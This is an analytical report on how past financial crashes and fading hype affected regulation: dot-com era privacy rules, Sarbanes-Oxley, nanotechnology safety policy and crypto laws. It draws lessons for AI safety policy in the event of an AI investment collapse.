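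In June 2001 CMGI stopped funding AdForce, which closed the next month, according to Internet News' *AdForce Pulls the Plug* (2001). CMGI also declined to renew a $50 million loan to Engage, which by then included Flycast and AdKnowledge. MediaPost's *AdNetwork Focus* (2002) recounts that Engage sold AdKnowledge and shut its advertising network in September. Internet News' *Excite@Home Drops MatchLogic Like a Hot Rock* (2001) reported that Excite@Home, which was running out of cash, announced the closure of its subsidiary MatchLogic later that month. Five of the twelve names were therefore gone in one summer, because the crash had destroyed their business, regardless of their views on the FTC.

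The fading threat of legislation better explains why so few others replaced them. In 2002 the initiative created an associate membership for companies that did not have to follow its rules, and 24/7 Media, a founding member, became an associate. By 2005 the initiative had seventeen associates and seven full members. One of the associates was TRUSTe, the organisation that was supposed to enforce the rules. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone ever carried out the audits the code required. In 2007 the FTC scheduled a public meeting on the subject, and companies began to join again.

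BBBOnline's seal was the strictest of the five schemes and lasted the longest. It had outside checks on members and a procedure for complaints, though its strict requirements may also have kept it small.

### What stopped the privacy law

The change of administration seems to have mattered most at the FTC. The vote in May 2000 was 3–2, and the new chairman replaced one of the three in the majority, so a single appointment was enough to remove that majority. Swindle's dissent shows that opposition to a law was well established before the crash had done much damage. The crash may have helped elect Bush, but he won Florida by only 537 votes, so almost anything could have decided the election.

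The attacks of 11 September 2001 came three weeks before Muris's speech, but he had spent four months preparing his privacy plan and said that national security was outside the FTC's remit. The attacks probably affected Congress more. They took up time that senators might have spent on the Hollings bill and made surveillance look more useful. In October 2001 Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which made it easier for law enforcement to monitor people online.

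The crash gave opponents of a privacy law a new argument about costs, but it gave Hollings one too. The industry also kept campaigning. In March 2001, a year after the peak, the Privacy Leadership Initiative announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign to show consumers how to protect their own privacy. Its backers were mostly large, established companies that could still afford it. If AI shares collapsed, the biggest firms could likewise still have plenty of money for lobbying, even if many start-ups failed.

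A general privacy law would probably have failed even without the crash. Congress hadn't passed one during the boom, and the FTC didn't ask for one until the boom was ending. The crash can therefore have raised the chance of failure only a little.

The crash did create a new privacy problem. Toysmart, an online toy shop, had promised never to share its customers' personal information. After it failed in 2000, it tried to sell its customer list, and the FTC sued. Smith describes a bankruptcy bill that would have restricted such sales, but it also expired when the 2001–2002 Congress ended. Similarly, a failing AI developer's most valuable assets might include the weights of its models, the numbers that a model learns in training, and its creditors might not care much who bought them.

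### Where a statute already existed

The European Union's privacy law survived the crash. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 required every member state to have a privacy law and an authority to enforce it. Its rules took effect in 1998 and stayed in force until 2018, when the General Data Protection Regulation replaced them, a succession in Peters and Hogwood's terms. During the crash, in July 2002, the EU also adopted a second directive, with rules on cookies and unsolicited email.

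Enforcement was much weaker than the written rules suggest. In 2003, the European Commission's first review of the 1995 directive found that the authorities lacked resources and that compliance was patchy. Compliance was also a problem with Safe Harbor, a 2000 scheme that let American companies receive Europeans' data if they certified that they met certain standards. Gellman and Dixon think it outlived most of the industry's own schemes because governments were involved. But studies in 2001, 2004 and 2008 all found companies that claimed to comply but didn't, and their number appeared to grow.

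Europe differs from the United States in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of having a statute. COPPA is a better test because it went through the same crash, change of government and attacks as the bills that failed. The FTC kept enforcing it, bringing four penalty cases in 2001, including one three days before Muris's speech. The penalties he listed were small, at $30,000 to $35,000. Children's privacy is also an unusually popular cause, so COPPA might have done well anyway. Still, COPPA was already law and could stay in force without the new vote in Congress that the Hollings bill needed to pass.

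### From Enron to Sarbanes-Oxley

For most of the first two years of the crash, Congress did little for people who had lost money. Then, in December 2001, Enron went bankrupt. The energy trading company had hidden debts in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company, and had shredded documents as investigators approached. Investors who might have blamed themselves for buying at the top could now blame the company and its auditor.

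Enron alone might have produced only a mild law. The House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and the accounting profession resisted a tougher one by Senator Paul Sarbanes. On 25 June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investment, which made its losses look like profits. Three weeks later the Senate passed the Sarbanes bill 97 to 0. Bush signed the final version on 30 July, more than two years after the Nasdaq's peak.

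The Hollings privacy bill was stuck in the same Senate, though it and the accounting bill had come out of committee about a month apart. Both would have imposed costs on companies during a bad year for business. Supporters of the accounting bill could point to famous culprits and to millions of people whose pensions had shrunk, while supporters of the privacy bill had surveys showing that people were worried.

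Sarbanes-Oxley deals almost entirely with whether investors can trust what companies tell them. It set up a board to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made chief executives personally certify the accounts. Section 404, its most disputed part, requires companies to assess the internal controls meant to catch errors and fraud, and requires auditors to check that assessment. The law did not address the personal data that many of the same companies had collected.

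### Do crashes cause regulation?

Five years before Sarbanes-Oxley, legal scholars at a conference discussed whether computers would change how governments regulate share trading. Banner replied in *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997) that crashes had produced most of the major bursts of new rules across 300 years in England and America, while new technology rarely had. The telegraph and the telephone, for example, had transformed trading without leading to any such burst.

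Every English securities rule proposed or passed in the eighteenth century came right after a sustained fall in prices. New York passed the first significant American securities law after the crash of 1792, and the federal securities laws of the early 1930s followed the crash of 1929. Banner's explanation is that many people always suspect share traders of cheating, having too much political influence and contributing nothing useful. Those suspicions have little effect during a boom because too many people are making money, but much of the opposition to new rules disappears when prices fall.

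Banner admitted that some crashes had brought no regulation and that some regulation had come without a crash, but his argument predicted a law that didn't yet exist. A broader study published by ECGI, a European network for research on corporate governance, compared the dates of corporate scandals and new rules in 26 countries over more than 200 years. According to a summary from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the study found that regulators tend to act after scandals. It found no evidence that the rules reduced later misconduct, and new rules even predicted more fraud, perhaps because companies moved into areas that the rules did not cover.

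Gerding (2006) argues in *The Next Epidemic* that share bubbles almost always coincide with epidemics of fraud, because bubbles weaken the laws that should prevent it. When prices are soaring, fraud is more profitable and fewer people check for it. The bubble therefore contributed a lot to the fraud of the Enron years. If Gerding is right, a collapse in AI shares would probably expose some frauds that the boom had concealed, and those scandals could do more than the fall in prices to bring about new laws.

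Some legal scholars think laws made this way are bad. Romano (2005) argues in *Quack Corporate Governance* that Sarbanes-Oxley met a political need but would do little to protect investors. The law required the directors who oversee a company's audit to be independent of its management, but the studies she reviewed found no link between that independence and company performance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the law was meant more to prevent fraud than to raise performance, though Romano also looked at studies of misstated accounts.

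Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, accepts that laws passed in a crisis have flaws but worries more that they are weakened afterwards. The financial industry normally gets its way because it is rich and well organised, while investors are numerous and badly organised. A crisis briefly gives politicians a reason to organise investors and pass a law. When the crisis ends, the industry regains control, officials apply the law half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators start to cut the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

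Some evidence supports the downward half of the curve. In Canada, securities enforcement rose after the 2008 financial crisis and then fell, according to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2018). In the United States, Coffee (2018) found that almost every change to financial rules since 2012 had loosened them, although he thought Europe was better protected against this kind of reaction. Congress also narrowed Section 404, exempting small listed companies from the auditor's check in 2010 and giving many newly listed ones a temporary exemption in 2012.

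But Congress has trimmed Sarbanes-Oxley several times without removing its main parts. *SOX after Ten Years* found the law "largely intact" apart from the changes to section 404. Schiffrin (2025) complained in *The Cost of Noncompliance with Financial Regulation* that a House committee was still holding a hearing in June 2025, almost 23 years after the law passed, on whether it cost too much. Congress made its first important cut to the law eight years after passing it, so the upward half of Coffee's curve matters more for a forecast that covers only a few years after a crash.

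### What follows for AI safety policy

This was only one crash, and the attacks of 11 September make its effects harder to judge. The voluntary schemes did worst because some members went out of business and the survivors had less reason to fear a law. Those two conditions could easily combine again. Voluntary AI commitments depend on similar pressure, so how well they held up after a crash would depend partly on whether legislators still seemed likely to act. If a crash made voters angry enough, companies might take their promises more seriously, as the advertising companies did when the FTC returned to the issue in 2007.

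A published promise can also have some legal force, because breaking a promise to customers can count as deception under ordinary consumer law. The FTC sued Toysmart on that basis. It might be able to treat an AI company's safety commitments the same way, though many are vague and companies usually reserve the right to change them.

If AI investment collapsed, bills that had not yet passed would be in a weak position. Hollings had a committee majority and sponsors from both parties for his privacy bill, but still ran out of time. Most bills fail in any Congress, so a crash would change the odds less for a long-shot bill than for one close to passing. Advocates who think a crash is likely have a good reason to accept a modest law during the boom instead of waiting for a better one.

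If Banner's pattern holds, an AI crash would bring new laws, probably after a year or two and probably about money. These laws could target hidden data-centre debt, deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, and inflated revenue claims, but they would not make AI models safer.

Coffee's account of systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down the whole financial system, suggests why investors might not ask for more. He calls preventing such a collapse a "political orphan". Even investors' usual representatives may side with the industry, because precautions can reduce lending and jobs. People who had just lost money on AI shares might similarly oppose safety rules that slowed a recovery.

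The exception would be a scandal in which the two kinds of harm overlapped. If a company had hidden test results showing that its model was dangerous, and its shares collapsed when the results came out, investors would have a financial reason to want honest safety reporting. Legislators could then require it in the same law as the accounting rules.

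## Nanotechnology safety rules after the excitement faded, 2000 to 2020

Nanotechnology is the study and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). Familiar substances can behave differently at that size. Silver particles look gold at 100 nanometres, green at 80 and blue at 40, according to PCAST's *The Seventh Assessment of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2023), a review by the US president's science advisers. Such effects greatly excited governments and investors in the early 2000s, but the excitement faded over a decade or so. Nanotechnology had no crash comparable to the fall in internet shares, so its history mostly shows how a slow loss of interest affects safety policy.

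### What people hoped for and feared

In 2000 President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a 2015 survey by the Congressional Research Service, lists hopes for replacement organs, contact lenses that track a diabetic's blood sugar, and a memory device the size of a sugar cube that could hold the whole Library of Congress. Most of the products on sale by 2015 were more modest, such as stain-resistant clothes and clear sunscreen.

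The most famous fear was "grey goo", a scenario in which microscopic machines that can build copies of themselves multiply out of control and destroy the living world. The engineer Eric Drexler warned of it in 1986, and the computer scientist Bill Joy revived the idea in a widely read magazine article in 2000. A more ordinary fear was that very small particles might get into lungs and cells in ways that larger ones can't, and some carbon nanotubes (rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms) have the long, thin shape of asbestos fibres. At least one campaign group demanded a moratorium on research and new products.

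Congress used one law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, to support nanotechnology research and address concerns about the technology. The House passed it by 405 votes to 19 and the Senate passed it unanimously. It authorised $3.679 billion for five agencies over four years. It also required a centre to study the effects on society, and a study of responsible development that had to consider self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence.

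### How the excitement faded

Investors lost enthusiasm first. Nanosys, a Californian start-up, planned to raise $100 million by selling shares in August 2004, an offering people called a "coming-out party" for the industry (Maestri, *Nanosys withdraws IPO*). The company had lost $25.8 million in three years (Maestri) and had no products on sale (InformationWeek, 2004). On 4 August it withdrew the offering and blamed the market. That explanation is believable, because the Nasdaq had fallen nearly 10% since the start of July and other companies were also postponing or shrinking their offerings (CNN/Money, 2004). Nanosys survived and later made light-emitting nanocrystals for television screens. Venture investment in nanotechnology held up for a few more years, then fell in 2009 along with venture investment in most other fields.

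Press coverage peaked at different times in different countries. *Risk Perception of Nanotechnology*, an analysis for Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR), found that the leading German newspapers and magazines published 248 articles on nanotechnology in 2004 and 170 in 2007. American coverage was still growing in 2006. Technology Law Source's *New survey shows increase in 2006 newspaper/wire coverage of alleged nano-EHS risks* (2007) reported 50% more newspaper articles that year than in 2005.

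But few of these articles were about danger. *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks* (Friedman and Egolf, 2011) found an average of only 36.7 articles a year on the risks across 20 American newspapers, 9 British newspapers and two wire services from 2000 to 2009. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* describes an American sample in which 24% of items mentioned a risk, most often that of losing money on an investment. The public alarm in the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle therefore barely happened, and there was little of it to fade.

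Government money lasted longer than investors' enthusiasm:

| Fiscal year | Initiative's budget | Safety research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $1,424 million | $48 million | 3.4% |
| 2010 | $1,913 million | $90 million | 4.7% |
| 2013 | $1,550 million | $115 million | 7.4% |
| 2015 (estimate) | $1,488 million | $99 million | 6.6% |
| 2024 | $2,248 million | $54 million | 2.4% |
| 2026 (proposal) | $1,449 million | $16 million | 1.1% |

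The figures up to 2015 come from the Congressional Research Service. The last two rows come from the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) and cover a different category, "responsible development", so they aren't exactly comparable with the earlier figures.

The Initiative's regular budget peaked in 2010, six years after the Nanosys withdrawal. Agencies had also received $511 million of stimulus money for nanotechnology in 2009, so federal support grew during the worst recession in decades. Spending on safety research peaked later. Between 2010 and 2013 it grew by 28% while the total fell by 19%. Much of the fall in the total came from the Defense Department, whose share dropped by $256 million in a single year, so the decline is weak evidence that the government as a whole had lost interest.

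Safety funding eventually shrank. The Environmental Protection Agency's nanotechnology budget fell from $15.1 million in 2015 to $4.3 million in 2024, even though the Initiative's total had reached a new high in cash terms, though not after inflation, when 2010 was still higher. For 2026, the White House proposed ending nanotechnology funding at the federal institute for workplace safety research, but such requests are a poor guide to what Congress will do. For 2020, the White House requested $1.469 billion for the whole Initiative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, but PCAST puts actual spending at $1.8 billion to $1.9 billion a year from 2020 onwards.

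### A law that outlived its funding clauses

An American programme normally needs both an authorisation from Congress, which permits spending and often suggests an amount, and an appropriation, which supplies the money. The 2003 act's authorisations ran out in 2008. That year the House voted 407 to 6 to renew and amend the act, but the Senate never voted on the bill. The House tried again in 2009, and in 2010 legislators dropped the renewal from a larger science bill before passing it.

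IEEE Spectrum's *Will the US Congress Reauthorize the National Nanotechnology Initiative?* reports that witnesses at a hearing urged Congress to renew the act so that the Initiative would not falter. The Initiative continued without faltering, as Congress kept appropriating money and many of the act's other provisions had no end date. In 2023 PCAST advised the president to work with Congress to end or substantially revise the act, arguing that nanotechnology had matured and no longer needed so much management. In April 2026 the White House was still publishing the annual report that the act requires.

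The failure to renew the nanotechnology law probably harmed safety policy more than research. The 2008 bill would have made one White House official responsible for planning research on safety and social effects. The agencies later appointed a safety coordinator anyway, but an administration can drop an appointment more easily than a legal duty. To meet the requirement for a centre to study social effects, the National Science Foundation set up centres at two universities, but their grants ended around 2016.

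### From a voluntary programme to a reporting rule

The main American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, already gave the EPA some power over nanomaterials. A company has to notify the agency before it makes a "new" chemical. If the chemical is already on the agency's inventory, it counts as "existing" and the company can usually go ahead. The EPA classified substances by molecular identity and ignored particle size. Carbon nanotubes therefore counted as new, but titanium dioxide nanoparticles counted as existing, even if they behaved differently from the ordinary powder.

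The EPA gave new nanomaterials a proper review. According to its *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), it had received more than fifty notices about them since January 2005. Where it saw a need, it limited uses and releases, made companies provide gloves and respirators, or required tests.

For existing chemicals, the agency first asked companies to provide information voluntarily. In January 2008 it opened the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which had a basic part, where companies handed over information they already had, and a testing part, where they helped pay for new tests. The agency approached more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations. By December, 29 companies and associations had sent information on 123 materials, and four companies had agreed to join the testing part. A similar British scheme had received 11 submissions in a little over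 two years.

The EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market. This is a rough figure, based on comparing the submissions with a commercial catalogue and a list of consumer products. Neither source verified manufacturers' claims, and both included products that the chemicals law may not cover, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Very few of the submissions included toxicity studies. In its report, the agency called the programme successful so far but admitted that most companies seemed "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The Environmental Defense Fund's *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) reached the harsher conclusion stated in its title.

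The programme ended on schedule after about two years, and the EPA turned to section 8(a) of the chemicals law, which lets it order companies to report what they know. It proposed a rule in April 2015 and published the final version on 12 January 2017. Arnold & Porter's *EPA Issues Final Rule Requiring Reporting on Nanoscale Substances* (2017) describes it as the first federal environmental regulation with reporting requirements specifically for nanomaterials. The rule had taken "over a decade of effort", according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA Promulgates Final TSCA Reporting and Recordkeeping Rule for Nanoscale Materials* (2017). In a supporting document, the EPA (2017) justified the rule partly by the gaps revealed by the voluntary programme, which had drawn a poor response.

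The EPA's rule (2017) required makers of certain nanomaterials to report once on production, exposure and any existing health information, and it requires anyone planning a new form to report before making it. It does not require new tests. The agency had said in 2009 that it would also consider a testing rule, but it never adopted one.

The reporting rule came out eight days before President Trump took office. The new administration delayed it from May to August 2017, and the industry letter *Request for Continued Stay of Nanoscale Materials Reporting Rule* (2017) asked for a longer delay, until six months after the EPA issued guidance. The rule still took effect in August. That year Congress used a fast-track procedure to repeal more than a dozen regulations from the end of the Obama administration, but it left this one alone, perhaps because the rule was too small and technical to be worth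 the trouble.

### A city ordinance and a think-tank project

In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first American city to regulate nanomaterials. The council added a paragraph to the city's existing disclosure rules for hazardous materials, requiring any facility that produced or used manufactured nanoparticles to report what it knew about their toxicity and how it would handle them safely. The paragraph has stayed in the municipal code, but its practical effect is probably small, since it covers one city and cannot bind the large federal laboratory nearby.

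The best-known outside watchdog was the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, which the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, started in 2005 with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts. It commissioned research on regulation and kept the list of consumer products that the EPA used as a benchmark in 2009. It also tracked press coverage, and its *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News* (2007) reported that American news stories about nanotechnology's risks rose from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006. The project wound down around 2010 as its main funding ended, and some of its staff moved on to synthetic biology, a newer concern. The product list went without updates until the Wilson Center and researchers at Virginia Tech revived it in 2013.

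### Europe's rules came later and went further

The European Union put duties specific to nanomaterials into several laws:

| EU law | What it requires for nanomaterials | In application from |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics Regulation (2009) | Advance notice to the European Commission for many products; "nano" on the ingredient list | July 2013 |
| Biocidal Products Regulation (2012) | Separate risk assessment; "nano" on the label | September 2013 |
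| Food information regulation (2011) | "Nano" on the ingredient list | December 2014 |
| Revised annexes to REACH (2018) | Specific safety data on each nanoform | January 2020 |

The EU was already rewriting its rules on cosmetics, food labels and biocides (products such as disinfectants). Members of the European Parliament who cared about nanomaterials got clauses about them into the new texts, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to find time for a separate nanotechnology bill.

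Since 2007, REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, has required companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with safety data. The Commission held that REACH already covered nanomaterials because they are substances. But a company could register a substance without saying much about its nanoform, and in April 2009 the Parliament called for changes. REACH lets the Commission amend its technical annexes without the full legislative process if a committee of national officials supports the change and neither the Parliament nor the member states' ministers object. The Commission used this power in December 2018, almost a decade after the Parliament's call. The delay was partly because officials had to agree on what a nanomaterial was.

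Europe began acting before interest in nanotechnology had disappeared. The EU adopted the cosmetics law in 2009, before American spending peaked, and as late as 2014 a European Parliament committee backed a moratorium on nanomaterials in food. But the REACH requirements took effect 16 years after German press coverage began to decline, so public excitement probably did not cause them.

### Does an existing law protect a safety rule?

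This record fits the theory that safety rules survive if they are attached to an existing statute, while free-standing programmes do not. The reviews of new chemicals, the 2017 rule, the Berkeley paragraph and the European duties were all part of broader laws, and all of them lasted. The stewardship programme and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies were not part of any such law, and both ended.

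The 2003 act is a problem for the theory because it covered only nanotechnology and still outlasted its authorisations by many years. It had a different kind of protection, since it supported research money for many agencies and universities, and nobody was lobbying hard against that. The programmes that ended are also a problem, because they were temporary from the start. The EPA had planned a two-year programme, and foundations rarely fund a project forever. These endings don't show that fading interest caused the programmes to end, although stronger interest might have won them an extension.

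A host statute clearly removed the need for another vote. The EPA and the Commission could tighten the rules years after nanotechnology left the headlines because legislators had already given them the power. The Hollings privacy bill had no host statute to rely on after the dot-com crash. But having the power didn't make officials act quickly, and the EPA took eight years to go from its disappointing interim report to a rule. Nor did it protect their budgets. In a mild case of hollowing out, an agency with less to spend on nanotechnology research may struggle to make good use of the reports companies must file.

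### Did policy fade because the danger did?

Perhaps American policy stayed light because the dangers turned out smaller than people had feared. That is plainly true of grey goo, and Congress did no harm by forgetting about it. Nobody has built a self-replicating machine of the kind Drexler imagined, and by 2004 Drexler himself was arguing that molecular-scale manufacturing would not need one.

The evidence on particles is more mixed. The EPA said in 2009 that no material in its voluntary programme had yet required action to prevent unreasonable risk. This is not very reassuring, because few companies had sent toxicity data. In 2008, researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos causes. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too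 little evidence to classify the others. Titanium dioxide food colouring contains some nanoscale particles. The EU banned it in 2022 because its food safety agency could not rule out that the colouring damages DNA.

The worry narrowed from nanotechnology in general to particular materials, which made general programmes less useful. That is a good reason for some of the decline. It also fits how regulators treated the nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient in the best-known COVID-19 vaccines. They assessed these nanoparticles as medicines, and hundreds of millions of people received them.

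The danger can't be the whole explanation, however. American and European officials had access to the same toxicology research, yet the EU required new safety data and labels while the United States required only a one-time report. American spending on safety research also kept growing until 2013, when the Initiative's total budget was already falling, which suggests that budgets follow concern with a long delay. Precautions such as respirators and limits on releases may also have protected workers, in which case the policy partly explains the lack of an obvious disaster. Nobody has data good enough to separate these explanations.

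### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI safety policy has the same weakness as the stewardship programme wherever it depends on companies volunteering information. Companies gave the programme the easiest material, such as product descriptions, and very little of what a regulator would need to judge the danger. If AI companies voluntarily reported less after a crash, a careful record of what was missing could still help a later regulator, as it helped the EPA. It would help most where a law already allowed the regulator to act, as the EU AI Act does for the largest models.

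AI investment is far larger than nanotechnology investment was. PCAST counted about 3,700 American nanotechnology companies in 2017, with 171,000 workers and $42 billion in revenue, excluding larger firms that did some nanotechnology. The Initiative spent about $40 billion in the two decades to 2022, according to the National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure*. Goldman Sachs's estimate of AI-related capital spending in 2026 alone is about 19 times that. Investors could lose interest in nanotechnology without most voters noticing, whereas a collapse in AI investment would affect pensions, jobs and probably elections.

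Nanotechnology was also funded differently from AI. By one estimate, governments worldwide spent at least as much as companies on nanotechnology research until 2010, and American public funding rose through the recession. Private companies pay for most AI development, so a crash would directly reduce its funding. We therefore can't learn much from nanotechnology about sudden losses, bailouts or angry investors. We can learn more about the years after the anger has passed, when officials work through technical rules that few people are watching.

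The most important difference between nanotechnology and AI may be that the machines in the worst nanotechnology scenario were never built, while advanced AI systems already exist and kept improving in 2026 as share prices fell. A government that let its AI safety rules lapse after a crash could not count on the danger fading too.

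## Cryptocurrency crashes, new laws and the AI safety money lost with FTX, 2017 to 2026

Cryptocurrency prices crashed in 2018 and again in 2022, and both times they reached new records within about two years. Interest in nanotechnology only faded slowly, so crypto is a better guide to what happens to strict rules once the companies that disliked them are rich again. The second crash also bankrupted a major donor to AI safety research, so it is the closest we have to a test of how a financial collapse affects the field's funding.

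### Token sales and the crash of 2018

A cryptocurrency is a digital token, and a network of computers, rather than a bank, records who owns it. In the boom of 2017, hundreds of start-ups raised money through initial coin offerings, selling new tokens to the public with the promise that the tokens would be useful or valuable later. Most people trade tokens on exchanges such as Coinbase and Binance, which also hold their customers' money. An exchange is something like a stock market, a broker and a bank in one company, and Congress had never written a law for such a business.

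Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, fell from nearly $20,000 in December 2017 to a little over $3,000 a year later. Many of the tokens from the 2017 offerings became worthless. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded with laws from the 1930s. It had already warned in July 2017 that a token could be a security (an investment like a share). A company normally can't sell securities to the public without registering them and publishing information about itself. In November 2018 the SEC fined two small start-ups $250,000 each, its first fines purely for failing to register a token sale.

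Larger cases took longer. The messaging company Telegram had raised $1.7 billion for a token it never released. The SEC sued in October 2019, and in June 2020 Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors. But Block.one, which had raised about $4 billion in the biggest offering of all, settled for $24 million.

Congress passed no crypto law in response to this crash. That counts against Banner's theory that crashes produce most new securities rules, though he allowed for exceptions. The losses were probably too small to matter much in Washington, since they barely affected pensions or banks.

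### Terra, FTX and a bill that lost its backer

The next boom peaked in November 2021, with bitcoin near $69,000. The crash that followed became much worse in May 2022, when TerraUSD failed. TerraUSD was a stablecoin, a token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar. Most stablecoin issuers hold a dollar or a safe bond for every token. TerraUSD's makers instead let anyone swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna, which was newly created for each swap. That worked while people wanted Luna. When holders rushed to swap, the system had to create more and more Luna, which drove Luna's price towards zero. About $40 billion in market value disappeared within days, and several crypto lenders failed that summer.

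The exchange FTX, which investors had valued at $32 billion, seemed to be surviving, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was offering rescue loans to weaker firms. In early November 2022 customers began to doubt FTX and tried to withdraw their money, but about $8 billion of it was missing. FTX had let Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, use customers' deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

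Until then he had been the most popular crypto executive in Washington, and he had been lobbying for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Agriculture Committee, introduced the bill in August 2022. It would have put exchanges that trade bitcoin and similar tokens under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a much smaller regulator than the SEC, and required them to protect customers' money. Some people in the industry thought the bill suited big exchanges like his and would hurt software that lets people trade without an exchange.

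FTX's bankruptcy seemed to show the need for the bill's rule protecting customers' money, and the CFTC's chairman asked the committee for the new powers on 1 December 2022. But FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had also wanted the bill. The committee never voted on it, and it expired on 3 January 2023.

The bill would probably have failed anyway, because its sponsors introduced it only five months before the end of a Congress. But an AI safety bill could get into the same trouble if a developer helped to draft it and then collapsed in disgrace. The developer's support would become a reason to distrust the bill, even if the bill was good.

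### Lawsuits in America and a statute in Europe

Without a new law, American regulators again relied on existing ones. The CFTC sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, in March 2023. The SEC sued Binance on 5 June and Coinbase, the largest American exchange, the next day, arguing that both ran unregistered securities exchanges. In November Binance pleaded guilty to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned.

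A clearer sign of the crash's influence comes from California. In September 2022 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to license crypto companies, calling it premature. Thirteen months later, after FTX collapsed, he signed a similar one. The state then delayed the licensing rules by a year, to July 2026.

The European Union had a law nearly ready, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA. The European Commission had proposed it in September 2020, largely because Facebook's plan for its own currency had alarmed governments the year before. MiCA requires exchanges to get a licence and keep customers' assets separate from their own, and issuers of stablecoins to hold proper reserves. Negotiators agreed on the text on 30 June 2022, seven weeks after Terra failed and more than four months before FTX did. Parliament approved it in April 2023 by 517 votes to 38, and ministers adopted it in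 May. The stablecoin rules applied from June 2024 and the rest from December.

Neither crash produced MiCA, because the main decisions came earlier. Terra may have hurried the negotiators, and FTX gave supporters a clear example of why customers' assets should be kept separate from a company's own. The crashes didn't harm the law either, although European companies could have argued that 2023 was a terrible year for new costs.

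### Election money and dropped cases

Bitcoin passed its 2021 record in March 2024, and by then the industry had rebuilt its political power. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had been among its biggest political donors in 2022, but other companies soon replaced them. They gave mainly through Fairshake, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its chief backers include Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Lang and Price, 2026, *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*). The SEC was suing both Coinbase and Ripple at the time, which gave them a strong reason to donate.

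Lang and Price recount how the crypto industry helped to elect dozens of friendly legislators in 2024. Its most famous target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto and the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He lost his seat after crypto groups spent about $40 million to help his opponent. Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned crypto, which suggests that the public had stopped thinking about the industry rather than forgiven it, while legislators could see what had happened to Brown.

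The change in Congress had begun before the election. In May 2024 the House voted 279 to 136 for a bill the cryptocurrency industry wanted, with 71 Democrats in favour. The Senate never voted on it.

The new Trump administration reversed the enforcement policy within months. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase on 27 February 2025 and its case against Binance on 29 May. In April the Justice Department disbanded its special crypto enforcement team, and in October Trump pardoned Zhao.

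In July 2025, Congress passed its first major crypto law, the GENIUS Act, which requires issuers of dollar stablecoins to hold one dollar in cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for each dollar of tokens. Terra's design could not meet that requirement, so American law did adopt one lesson of 2022, three years later and with the industry's support. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, praised the act as a "light-touch approach", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026).

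### American crypto law in late 2026

The GENIUS Act covers only stablecoins. For everything else, the industry wanted the Clarity Act, a bill of more than 600 pages that would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC most of it. Opponents saw this as a way to get a weaker regulator, which the industry denied (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026). The bill Bankman-Fried wanted in 2022 also favored the CFTC, and his disgrace set that idea back only for a while.

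The House passed the Clarity Act in 2025, but the bill failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026. It got 49 of the 60 votes it needed, and the 50 opponents included all Democrats and four Republicans, CBS News reported. Daodu (2026), in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, thought it unlikely to pass before it expires on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, and some in the House are already discussing a broader bill with more protection for investors.

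The election also showed that a large budget can achieve little in a bad year. Grigera Naón (2026) found in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that crypto committees spent more than $170 million of the roughly $260 million they had raised. About $64 million of that went to the Senate race in Ohio, to support Jon Husted and oppose Sherrod Brown, who was trying to return to the Senate. Brown won, as did the Democrat running against Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, the chairman of the House subcommittee on digital assets.

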